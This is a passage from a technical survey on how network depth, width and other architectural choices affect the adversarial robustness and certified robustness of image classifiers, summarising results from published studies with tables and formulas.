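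The best network, 9-7-1, has 17 blocks and 38 layers, four more layers than the baseline. It has fewer weights because only one of its blocks is in the last stage, which contains about three quarters of the baseline's weights. The number of channels doubles from one stage to the next, so a block in the last stage has about 16 times as many weights as a block in the first. Every block takes about the same amount of arithmetic, because the image shrinks as the channels multiply. By this estimate, the 9-7-1 network takes slightly more compute than the baseline.

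Narrowing the last stage worked about as well as shortening it. Reducing its width factor from 10 to 4 while keeping all 15 blocks also gave about 54%, with 17 million weights. Removing the last stage entirely left the network 2 points below the baseline. None of 25 combinations of the best depths and widths beat narrowing the last stage alone.

Huang and colleagues then scaled all the widths of this narrowed design together:

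| Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 80.6% | 50.9% |
| 4.27 | 84.3% | 54.1% |
| 17.05 | 87.0% | 55.0% |
| 38.33 | 87.7% | 55.3% |
| 68.12 | 88.1% | 55.4% |

The first fourfold increase in size added 3.2 points. The last fourfold increase, from 17 to 68 million, added 0.4.

Huang and colleagues' general bound on the Lipschitz constant can't explain why the last stage matters more than the others. In their measurements, reducing the depth or width of the last stage made the whole network's output less sensitive to attacks and raised its perturbation stability. Narrowing the first stage made that stage less sensitive but not the whole network. They suggest that the last stage matters more because it is closest to the output.

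The exact ranking of the 125 networks is weak evidence. They were compared on 10,000 test images, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about half a point, and the top of a long list tends to include lucky results. The pattern across stages is stronger evidence, and it carried over to other training methods. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD, the redesigned network beat a standard one of about the same size by 0.9 points with ordinary adversarial training and by 1.6 with TRADES. Adding 500,000 training images and a method that uses them helped both networks much more, raising their accuracy from between 49% and 53% to about 61%, and shrank the redesign's advantage to 0.6 points.

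### Networks without shortcuts

All these deep networks have residual connections. Standard training can work without them, even at 10,000 layers, if the starting weights are critical or orthogonal. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023) proved in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* that deep, narrow networks without residual connections generally can't be trained adversarially.

At critical initialisation, each layer multiplies the squared gradient by a factor $\chi$ of 1. Kumano and colleagues added a term to the training loss that measures how far an attack moves the output. The easiest way to reduce this term is to shrink the weights, and for early training they derived

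$$\chi(t) = 1 - \frac{c\,\epsilon\,t}{m}$$

where $t$ is training time, $m$ is the width and $c$ depends on the type of attack and the numbers of inputs and outputs. A network that starts at the critical point therefore drifts into the ordered phase, where gradients vanish.

The drift does more harm in deeper networks, because the squared gradient that reaches the first layer of an $N$-layer network is scaled by $\chi^N$. In a 20-layer network, it falls to a ten-thousandth of its original size when $\chi$ reaches 0.63. A 40-layer network reaches the same point when $\chi$ is 0.79, which takes a little over half as long. The speed of the drift is inversely proportional to the network's width.

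A residual block multiplies the squared gradient by 1 plus a term that depends on its weights. Shrinking the weights moves this factor towards 1 but never below it, so small weights can't make the gradient vanish. Kumano and colleagues proved that residual networks stay trainable in the same setting, even without carefully chosen starting weights.

Their experiments on MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 0.3, agreed with the theory. A 20-layer network without shortcuts failed to fit the attacked training images at a width of 256 but succeeded at 512. With standard training, networks of every depth and width tested fitted the data.

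Kumano and colleagues also tracked the Fisher–Rao norm, a capacity measure of how strongly the output responds to proportional changes in the weights. Its initial value is proportional to depth, and it then falls at a rate proportional to $N^2/m$. A network twice as deep starts with twice the capacity but loses it four times as fast, unless it is also four times as wide. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that width lowers stability, because width can help a network fit attacked images and still make its predictions easier to change at a fixed $\lambda$.

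The proofs cover only early training, when the weights still behave like independent random numbers, and Kumano and colleagues report that some predictions diverge from the measurements later in training. The result also doesn't rule out shallow networks without shortcuts. Huang and colleagues trained VGG-11, which has 11 layers and no residual connections, to 40% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. DenseNet-121, whose layers also receive the outputs of earlier ones, reached 50% with fewer weights.

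### Scaling since 2024

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness grows with size, data and compute. They trained eight WideResNets with 28 to 82 layers and 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted the loss on attacked images with the formula

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{P^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the artificial images. With good images, the best use of ten times more compute was to make the network about 3.6 times larger and the dataset about 2.7 times larger. With poor images, extra data was worth less, and more of the compute should go into the network.

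Using these fits, they trained a 94-layer network with a width factor of 16 on 300 million artificial images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 73.7%, up from the previous record of 71.1%, and training took more than $10^{21}$ operations. They found that earlier record-setting networks were too large for their data. With the same compute, a network a third the size of one of these was 1 point more robust.

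Scaling alone will not solve the problem. The fits predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, around a billion times the compute of the record run. In a small test, people also gave only about 90% of the attacked images their original label, because some attacks had changed the image so much that the label no longer fitted. Part of the remaining error at this perturbation limit therefore comes from wrong labels in the test.

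The formula has no separate term for depth, so it gives the same result for a deep, narrow network and a shallow, wide one with the same number of weights. Huang and colleagues, however, found differences of several points between such networks. The 94-layer record is therefore evidence that large networks help, but it doesn't show that their depth is the reason.

Progress on CIFAR-100 has been slower. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, was a network from 2023, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million artificial images. Its robust accuracy is 42.7% and its clean accuracy is 75.2%. The CIFAR-10 version of this design that Bartoldson and colleagues used has 267 million weights. The second entry adds an operation called MeanSparse to the same trained network. It scored 44.8% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the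 new operation reduced that to 42.3%, slightly below the original network. The leaderboard gives each entry's architecture but not its training compute, so it can't show which designs are efficient.

### Language models

Work on language models has mostly compared models of different sizes. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) relates robustness to model size and to the compute available for attack and defence. It describes earlier findings as mixed, with larger models more robust in some tests and less robust in others. Many attacks on language models succeed more often with more compute, so comparing a few model sizes at one attack budget supports only limited conclusions.

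Language models usually gain layers and width together as they grow, so comparisons across sizes can't show whether extra layers alone make a model easier or harder to attack. To isolate depth, researchers would have to train models with the same number of weights but different numbers of layers, and attack them all with the same range of compute budgets.

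## Architectures chosen for accuracy and tested under attack

Depth is one of many architectural choices. Designers also decide how quickly the first layers shrink the image, which nonlinearity to use and how to order the operations in a block. They usually judge these choices by clean accuracy. *Exploring robust architectures for deep artificial neural networks* (2022) describes the link between architecture and robustness as "less explored", although researchers routinely study architectures to improve predictive performance. If designs chosen for accuracy turn out to be fragile, different choices might make networks more robust with few drawbacks.

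### How far design work ignores attacks

There is good evidence that robustness researchers have rarely varied the architecture. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, knew of no controlled experiments on CIFAR-10 that varied both the depth and the width of WideResNets. Most studies used a network of 28 or 34 layers with a width factor of 10. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, noted that the WideResNet, a 2016 design, was still the most studied convolutional network in adversarial training. The top CIFAR-100 entry on the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026 was also a WideResNet.

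The evidence that architecture researchers ignore attacks is less direct. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) write in *NERO-Net* that automated design by evolution has historically put predictive performance ahead of robustness. In *On Adversarial Robustness*, Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues say much the same about automated design in general. Both groups describe a gap that their own work sets out to fill, and neither counts how many architecture papers include attack tests.

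The gap in evidence has also narrowed. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* reports on more than 1,200 adversarially trained networks, and Valentim and colleagues cite a 2023 dataset that adds robustness measurements to an existing benchmark of architectures.

### Why attack tests are less common

Image benchmarks mostly rank networks by accuracy on unaltered images, which takes only one forward pass per image to measure. Testing against strong attacks takes far more computation. Gowal and colleagues tested each finished network with two attacks of 100 steps, each with five restarts, and a third attack of 200 steps with ten restarts. An image on which all three attacks fail takes at least 3,000 gradient steps to test.

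Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. With ten attack steps per update, a 28-layer WideResNet took about 1.5 hours to train on 32 specialised processor cores. Networks with about four times as many weights took around five hours.

An architecture search repeats this computation for hundreds or thousands of candidates, so researchers often use weaker tests. Alparslan and Kim (2021), in *ATRAS*, used only FGSM because PGD and a third attack ran too slowly on an ordinary computer. *Exploring robust architectures for deep artificial neural networks* suggests avoiding some of the computation by estimating robustness before training, from the pattern of connections in the network. Its two measures, topological entropy and Ollivier–Ricci curvature, were most reliable for large networks and complex tasks.

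### Searching for accuracy alone

Neural architecture search generates and scores candidate networks automatically. If the score is clean accuracy, the search does not select for robustness. In 2021, Devaguptapu and colleagues compared searched networks with hand-made ones (ResNets, DenseNets and VGG-16), all with standard training. They attacked the networks using ten steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table gives the range of accuracies under attack. For ImageNet, a prediction counts as correct if the right class is among the top five.

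| Dataset | Attack | Hand-made networks | Searched networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 50–54% | 52–66% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 20–26% | 3–11% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 17–23% | 25–35% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 4–7% | 2–3% |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 33–62% | 48–60% |
| ImageNet | PGD | 2–10% | 3–6% |

On CIFAR-10, the searched networks had clean accuracy of about 97% to 98%, compared with 93% to 95% for the other networks. Most of them also did better under FGSM, but the ranking reversed under PGD.

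Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that hand-made networks gain the advantage as datasets grow and tasks get harder. On ImageNet, that advantage depends heavily on the DenseNets. DenseNet-169 was the best network in the table under both attacks, but ResNet-18 and VGG-16, also hand-made, did worse than every searched network. On average, the searched networks did better under FGSM (55% against 46%) and slightly worse under PGD (4.3% against 5.2%). EfficientNets, scaled-up versions of a searched network, reached 17% under PGD, more than any hand-made network.

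The number of images doesn't determine the ranking either. On Flowers-102, which has only 8,189 images but 102 similar classes, hand-designed networks had the best results under both attacks.

Testing with only ten PGD steps probably overstates the robustness of all these networks. NSGA-Net, one of the designs found by architecture search, kept 11.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in this comparison, but when Valentim and colleagues attacked a network from the same search method with 20 steps, its accuracy fell to zero. The networks in the comparison were also trained differently, so architecture may not explain the whole gap between the two groups.

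Devaguptapu and colleagues then tested whether the search itself caused the weakness. They used DARTS, which searches for one small cell of connected operations and stacks 20 copies of it. Networks built from random cells averaged 14.5% accuracy under PGD, compared with 7.1% for the searched cell, though results varied widely between runs. An ensemble of small random networks, with 20 cells in total, reached 21.7%. Its clean accuracy was 93.8%, about 3 points below the searched network's.

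They conclude that the problem lies in the search, not in the set of networks it chooses from. But the networks in the ensemble shared 600 training passes, so each trained for less time than the searched network. Shorter training may explain part of the difference.

### Searches that reward robustness

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) made an early attempt to include attacks in architecture search. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, they trained each candidate network for ten passes over 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, with PGD attacks on half of each batch, and scored it by its accuracy under FGSM attacks. They then widened the best candidate and trained it for 100 passes.

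The resulting network had 93.2% clean accuracy and 50.1% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. It was about as robust as the network of Mądry and colleagues from the same year, and its clean accuracy was 5.9 points higher. Cubuk and colleagues also applied the same adversarial training to a network from an accuracy-only search. The robust design had 17% higher accuracy under PGD than that network, with 3.5 million weights instead of 4.9 million.

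The 50.1% is an upper limit. The mixed training is also a reason for caution, because the ImageNet network that Xie and Yuille later trained on such a mix failed completely against a long attack.

Cubuk and colleagues also compared 9,360 candidates from a related search. Robust accuracy rose with clean accuracy but depended only weakly on the number of weights. Candidates with more than 85% clean accuracy still differed by up to 22 points in robust accuracy. The best design from this search was longer and narrower than the designs earlier searches had found for clean accuracy.

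Architecture changed how many errors an attack caused, but not how the errors grew with the size of a very small attack. In every model they tested, from linear classifiers to deep ImageNet networks, the share of predictions that FGSM or PGD flipped was roughly proportional to $\epsilon$. Margins explain this. Suppose an attack of size $\epsilon$ can close a gap of $k\epsilon$ between the top two scores, where $k$ depends on the input-output Jacobian, and a share $c$ of images falls in each unit of margin near zero. Then

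$$\text{share flipped} \approx c\,k\,\epsilon$$

With $c = 0.05$ and $k = 2$ per pixel level, a change of half a level closes a margin of 1 and flips about 5% of predictions. A better architecture can lower $c$ or $k$, but even a tiny perturbation will flip some predictions as long as some images have margins close to zero. The same rule applies to linear classifiers, so depth does not cause it.

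### A search without adversarial training

NERO-Net, which Valentim and colleagues published in March 2026, uses only standard training in its search, because training candidate networks on attacked images would make it hard to tell how much of their robustness comes from the architecture. The evolutionary search starts from an NSGA-Net and tests four altered copies of the current best network in each of 100 generations. Each copy trains on CIFAR-10 for 10 minutes by default and 30 at most.

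After a warm-up period, the score combines clean accuracy $C$ with $A$, the share of correctly classified images that withstand FGSM at 8/255:

$$F = \frac{17\,C A}{C + 16A}$$

This gives clean accuracy more weight. For the best candidate, with $C = 0.875$ and $A = 0.333$, one extra point of clean accuracy is worth about 2.3 points of $A$. Valentim and colleagues chose FGSM because a stronger attack would push every candidate's accuracy under attack close to zero, leaving the search no basis for choosing among them.

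Five runs tested 2,000 candidates, so training during the search took at most about 1,000 hours. Valentim and colleagues then trained the best design for longer, with and without attacks, and compared it with the NSGA-Net they had started from. Accuracy under attack in the table counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

| Training | Test | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
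| Standard | Clean | 95.6% | 93.5% |
| Standard | FGSM | 39.7% | 47.9% |
| Standard | 20-step PGD | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial | Clean | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial | AutoAttack | 47.1% | 40.4% |

The search improved accuracy under FGSM, the measure used in the search, but the network still failed almost completely under PGD. Valentim and colleagues acknowledge that calling the network robust would be misleading.

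After adversarial training, the evolved network's accuracy under AutoAttack over the whole test set was 34.0%, compared with about 40% for NSGA-Net. The evolved network has 26.7 million weights and NSGA-Net has 3.4 million, and Valentim and colleagues suggest that the shared training settings suited the smaller network better. The evolved network did better against perturbations limited by straight-line distance, withstanding 71.0% of attacks compared with 60.8% for NSGA-Net. A good score under FGSM with standard training therefore doesn't reliably identify the design that will be most robust after adversarial training.

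### Individual choices under adversarial training

Changing one part of a network at a time gives clearer evidence than comparing whole designs. Peng and colleagues did this in 2023 with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They trained each version with one attack step per update and tested it with 10-step PGD at a limit of 4/255. The unmodified network had 56.1% clean accuracy and 30.6% robust accuracy. The table gives each modified version's change from these figures in percentage points.

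| Change to ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Later downsampling | +1.0 | +2.5 |
| First layer split into separate 4 × 4 patches | −0.7 | +1.1 |
| 96 channels in the first layer instead of 64 | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | +2.1 | +3.5 |
| One nonlinearity per block instead of three | −8.6 | −5.8 |
| Channel attention | +1.8 | +2.1 |
| More blocks, each narrower | +1.8 | +3.3 |

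Most of these changes improved both measures. But the clean accuracies come from adversarially trained networks, so they don't show how the same changes would affect accuracy under standard training.

The gains also overlap. Together, the changes to depth and width, both first-layer settings, the channel attention and the nonlinearity raised robust accuracy by 9.1 points, while their separate gains add up to 12.8 points. The two first-layer changes added only 1.0 point once the blocks were deeper and narrower.

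### The first layers

Photographs contain a lot of redundant detail, so most networks reduce the resolution early. ResNet-50 halves it twice before the first residual block. With later downsampling, the second halving happens inside that block instead, so the early layers keep more detail.

Many transformers instead cut the image into separate patches and turn each into a list of numbers. Doing this in a ResNet-50 improved robustness less than later downsampling did, and slightly lowered clean accuracy. Peng and colleagues then let the 4 × 4 patches overlap. As the distance between neighbouring patches fell from four pixels to one, robust accuracy rose steadily from 31.7% to 33.2%, about the same as with later downsampling. Their results favour overlapping filters and a gradual loss of resolution.

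### Smooth nonlinearities

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero. SiLU, which computes $x/(1+e^{-x})$, has a similar shape, but its slope changes smoothly. This may give both the attack and the weight updates more useful gradients during adversarial training.

How much SiLU helps depends on the training method. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues found that SiLU raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.1 points with additional images. They found no consistent benefit from other smooth functions and still considered ReLU a good choice. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* reports that smooth functions usually did not beat ReLU with a basic training recipe, but that SiLU helped with a longer one that also averaged the weights over time. Even then, it was important to exempt the batch normalisation parameters from weight decay, which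 shrinks weights during training.

The 3.5-point gain on ImageNet came from training with a single attack step. Earlier work that Gowal and colleagues cite found smooth functions useful when the training attacks were weak, so the gain may be smaller with stronger attacks.

Using fewer nonlinearities is a clearer case of a choice made for accuracy that doesn't help in adversarial training. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, has one nonlinearity per block because this raised clean accuracy under standard training. The same change lowered both clean and robust accuracy in an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

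### Channel attention

A squeeze-and-excitation block, a common form of channel attention, averages each channel over the image. A small network uses these averages to assign each channel a factor $s$ between 0 and 1, and the block multiplies the channel by that factor. The network's hidden layer has $1/r$ as many units as there are channels.

The evidence on robustness conflicts. On CIFAR-10, *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* found that a standard block with $r = 16$ lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points and accuracy under 20-step PGD by 0.6. Adding a shortcut around the block turned these losses into gains of 0.3 and 0.4 points. With the shortcut, a channel $z$ is multiplied by $1 + s$, which lies between 1 and 2, so the block can no longer switch the channel off.

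Peng and colleagues suspected that the ratio $r = 16$ was the problem and tested other values on a smaller WideResNet, with full results in the supplement to *Robust Architectural Design Principles*. Smaller ratios worked better. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.8 points at $r = 4$ and by 0.5 at $r = 16$, but fell by 0.9 at $r = 64$. Because accuracy still rose at $r = 16$, the ratio can't fully explain the conflict. The two experiments also differed in block design, training method and network size, with about 27 million weights in one and 265 million in the other.

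### The order and structure of blocks

Many residual blocks apply the nonlinearity after each convolution, while pre-activation blocks apply it before. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* found that pre-activation substantially improved robustness in the basic two-layer block that WideResNets use. The order made little difference in bottleneck blocks, which narrow the signal, apply a 3 × 3 convolution and widen it again.

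The study then improved a WideResNet with 267 million weights step by step on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Block | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, pre-activation | 85.5% | 56.8% |
| Bottleneck, pre-activation | 85.5% | 57.5% |
| Convolution split into parallel groups | 85.5% | 57.5% |
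| Groups also linked in sequence | 86.3% | 59.5% |
| Channel attention with a shortcut | 86.6% | 60.5% |

Linking the groups in sequence gave the largest gain. Each group receives the previous group's output, so part of the signal passes through several convolutions within one block. This makes the network deeper in practice, although the usual layer count doesn't include the added depth. The bottleneck block helped mainly in large networks, and the basic block was better in small ones.

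### Deep and narrow or shallow and wide

A deeper network has to be narrower to keep the number of weights and the training time about the same. Gowal and colleagues compared a 46-layer WideResNet of width factor 15 with a 28-layer one of width factor 20, which has nearly the same number of weights and took about the same clock time to train. The deeper network's robust accuracy was 0.96 points higher on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.66 points higher with additional images. Repeated runs of a smaller network varied with a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, so the 0.66-point advantage could be partly chance.

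*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* looked for the best balance between depth and width. With 343 combinations of depths and 512 combinations of widths, simply having more blocks or channels did not reliably improve robustness. The distribution across stages mattered more, and the best networks had a small last stage. The study then held the arithmetic fixed and varied the share of depth:

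$$r_D = \frac{\sum D_i}{\sum D_i + \sum W_i}$$

Here $D_i$ is the number of blocks in stage $i$ and $W_i$ is its width factor. Robust accuracy rose until $r_D$ reached about 0.7, a depth-to-width ratio of 7:3, and then fell quickly. WideResNet-28-10 has 12 blocks and width factors totaling 30, so its $r_D$ is only 0.29. The recommended network that uses about as much arithmetic as WideResNet-28-10 has 35 blocks, or 74 layers by the WideResNet count. It was more robust than the standard 70-layer network of width factor 16, which uses eight times as much arithmetic.

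Peng and colleagues used a different measure, the average number of channels per block in a stage, leaving out the last of the $n$ stages:

$$\text{width-to-depth ratio} = \frac{W_1/D_1 + W_2/D_2 + \cdots + W_{n-1}/D_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

In this formula, $W_i$ is the number of channels. They sampled networks with three to six stages and found the best results on ImageNet at ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. ResNet-50 has a ratio of 32. Their redesigned version has a ratio of 9 and almost the same number of weights, but it has 27 blocks instead of 16, or 83 layers by the usual count.

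The two rules agree closely. By Peng and colleagues' measure, the recommended 74-layer network has a width-to-depth ratio of about 11, within their range, while WideResNet-28-10 has a ratio of 60. Both studies also found a limit to making networks deeper and narrower. Networks that went too far became less robust, and training became unstable as the ratio approached zero.

Some of the gain may come from the redesigned ResNet-50's smaller last stage rather than its depth. That stage has one block instead of three and about half as many channels. Huang and colleagues had found that shrinking the last stage improves robustness by itself.

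### Transformers and modern convolutional networks

Peng's supplement compares standard designs that were all adversarially trained the same way on ImageNet, with one attack step. Among the ResNets, accuracy under PGD at 4/255 rose with depth, from 24.6% with 18 layers to 30.4% with 50, 33.9% with 101 and 35.9% with 152. The redesigned ResNet-50 reached 39.7% with fewer than half the weights of ResNet-152.

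Newer designs did badly in this test. A small Swin transformer, which applies attention within local windows of the image, reached 18.5% accuracy under attack, and a small ConvNeXt reached 10.5%. Their clean accuracies were also low, at 38.8% and 21.4%, which suggests that they were not trained properly. These designs usually need different optimisers, lower learning rates and stronger data augmentation.

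In 2023, another group trained the small ConvNeXt with a method suited to it and reached 67.6% clean accuracy and 41.6% under AutoAttack at the same perturbation limit. The accuracy under attack was 31 points higher, even though the attack was stronger. The training method therefore mattered far more here than the differences between most architectures.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
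|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 63.9% | 35.0% |
| ConvNeXt, small | 29 | 67.6% | 41.6% |
| XCiT transformer, small | 26 | 72.3% | 41.8% |
| Redesigned ResNet-50 | 26 | 70.2% | 44.1% |
| Swin transformer, large | 88 | 74.4% | 38.6% |
| XCiT transformer, large | 104 | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| Redesigned WideResNet-101-2 | 104 | 73.4% | 48.9% |

The models behind these 2022 and 2023 figures were trained with different recipes, so gaps of a few points don't establish that one architecture is better. High clean accuracy also doesn't ensure robustness. The large Swin transformer had the highest clean accuracy in the table but was less robust than several much smaller networks.

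### Adding to adversarial training or replacing it

Architecture can clearly add to adversarial training, although the size of the gain varies. Peng and colleagues applied their full redesign to several networks and measured accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Dataset and network | Training | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 35.0% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 48.5% | 52.0% |
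| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 51.8% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | With 1 million artificial images | 65.0% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | With 50 million artificial images | 70.7% | 71.1% |

The gains on CIFAR-10 range from 0.3 to 3.5 points, and for the largest network they shrank as the training data grew. Data and training had a much larger effect. The original WideResNet-70-16 reached 50.2% accuracy with ordinary adversarial training and no artificial images, about 20 points below its result with 50 million artificial images.

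There is no comparable evidence that architecture can replace adversarial training. With only standard training, the evolved NERO-Net design withstood 20-step PGD on 0.1% of the images it had classified correctly. After adversarial training, it withstood the stronger AutoAttack on 40.4%. For NSGA-Net, which was not optimised for robustness, the figure rose from zero to 47.1%.

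## Layers built to limit sensitivity

Every robust accuracy reported so far was measured using an attack, so each is only an upper limit on the true value. A network with a known Lipschitz constant allows a stronger test, because the constant limits how far any perturbation of a given size can move the output, including perturbations that no attack has found.

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, a bound that can grow exponentially with depth. But if every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, at any depth. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe limiting each layer in this way as by far the most common design for networks with guaranteed robustness.

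### From a margin to a guarantee

Suppose the predicted class leads the runner-up by a margin $M$. To flip the prediction, an attacker first has to make the two scores equal. The smallest output change that does this lowers the top score by $M/2$ and raises the other by $M/2$. Its Euclidean length is

$$\sqrt{\left(\tfrac{M}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{M}{2}\right)^2} = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If the network's Lipschitz constant is $L$, an input change of length $\|\delta\|$ moves the output by at most $L\|\delta\|$. No input change shorter than

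$$r = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can therefore flip the prediction. This distance is the certified radius. With a margin of 0.5 and a constant of 1, it is about 0.35. Researchers commonly test at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, so this prediction would pass, as would any with a margin above 0.2.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the test radius. *LiST* (2026) points out that it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. Like class stability, the certified radius can be large even when the prediction is wrong.

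Computing the radius takes one forward pass. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, certified all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in less than a minute. The main alternative, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. It works with any classifier, but they say it needs 100,000 extra passes per image and its guarantee is wrong about 0.1% of the time.

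A large margin is not evidence of robustness if the network's Lipschitz constant is unknown. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of length 0.07 eliminated it. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a margin of only about 0.34, but its classification was certified not to change under any perturbation shorter than 0.24.

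### Why dividing the weights is not enough

The simplest way to limit a layer's sensitivity is to divide its weight matrix by the matrix's largest singular value. For example, a matrix that scales one direction by 3 and another by 0.5 then scales them by 1 and about 0.17. The layer's Lipschitz constant is now 1, but ten such layers in a row shrink the second direction by a factor of about 60 million.

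In a wide ReLU network at critical initialisation, the largest singular value of each weight matrix is about 2.8. Dividing every matrix by this value makes a typical signal about 33,000 times smaller after ten layers, and gradients shrink by the same factor during backpropagation. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) treats this shrinkage as a key obstacle to training networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant.

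Orthogonal matrices satisfy the limit without shrinking vectors in any direction, so gradients reach the early layers undiminished. Dynamical isometry relies on the same property at the start of training, and these networks maintain it throughout. The constraint that provides the guarantee therefore also helps keep a deep network trainable.

### Making orthogonal layers

One early method adds to the loss a penalty that grows as $W^\top W$ departs from the identity matrix. This only brings the weights close to orthogonal, so it doesn't guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1.

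Other methods train an unconstrained matrix $\theta$ and convert it into an orthogonal one at every step, for instance with

$$W = \exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$$

For a 2 × 2 matrix, this always gives a rotation, and training only changes the angle. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, used reflections instead:

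$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

This reverses the directions spanned by the columns of $V$ and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. The formula needs no iterative approximation, and $V$ can be much smaller than $W$, which saves time and memory.

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because orthogonal filter weights don't make the whole operation orthogonal. Lai and colleagues apply a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each spatial frequency. They make each matrix orthogonal and transform the result back.

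Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoided both the conversion and the convolutions. They started with orthogonal matrices and multiplied each one by a small rotation at every step. This kept the weights orthogonal apart from small numerical errors, which they corrected after each pass through the data. They also proved that, when the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, with or without a change of sign. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

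### Activations that preserve gradients

Because ReLU blocks some gradients, many Lipschitz networks instead use MaxMin, which sorts numbers in pairs. It turns (−1, 2) into (2, −1), while ReLU gives (0, 2). Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so it preserves the length of both the signal and the gradient. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of its channels and leaves the rest unchanged, which also preserves the gradient's length because every slope is 1 or −1.

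ReLU may still be suitable. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that residual networks with ReLU and a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with the same constant. However, attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, because the weights it applies to the input depend partly on that input. Hu, Zou and colleagues replaced attention in transformers with operations whose constants they could bound. The best of these transformers reached 63.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, at least 3 points below their residual network.

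### Training for larger margins

A Lipschitz constant of 1 gives useful guarantees only if the margins between class scores are large enough. Training therefore usually pushes the correct class's score above the others by a set amount. One method subtracts $\sqrt{2}\,L\epsilon$ from the correct class's score before computing the loss, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant and $\epsilon$ is the target radius.

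Lai and colleagues argue that Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to widen every margin. Their loss gives less weight to examples whose margins are already large, which leaves more capacity for the others.

### Certified accuracy and depth

In 2023, making these networks deeper often made them worse. Hu, Zou and colleagues compared three designs on CIFAR-10 with 256 channels, the same loss and a radius of 36/255:

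| Blocks | Plain convolutional | Ordinary residual | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | Training failed | 60.1% | 66.6% |

The usual bound on the Lipschitz constant of a residual block $x + g(x)$, which is 1 plus the constant of $g$, is loose. For $g(x) = -0.5x$, the bound is 1.5 but the true constant is 0.5. LiResNet uses a single convolution as $g$ and puts the nonlinearity after the addition, so $x + g(x)$ is one linear operation whose largest singular value can be estimated directly. The method computes the product of the layers' constants and trains the network for margins large enough to allow for it, rather than fixing each constant at 1.

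The gains from depth were small and soon levelled off. Certified accuracy reached 66.9% at 30 blocks and stayed there at 36. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it peaked at 30.7% with 24 blocks and fell to 30.4% with 36.

LipNeXt shows a similar pattern at a much larger scale. Its developers trained networks of different depths on 400 ImageNet classes and certified them at a radius of 1. The second column gives results for networks with a width of 2,048, and the third for networks whose width was adjusted to keep the total at about a billion weights.

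| Blocks | Certified accuracy, fixed width | Certified accuracy, fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22.4% | 28.6% |
| 16 | 24.7% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 26.2% | 30.0% |
| 64 | 26.9% | 29.6% |
| 128 | 26.8% | 28.9% |

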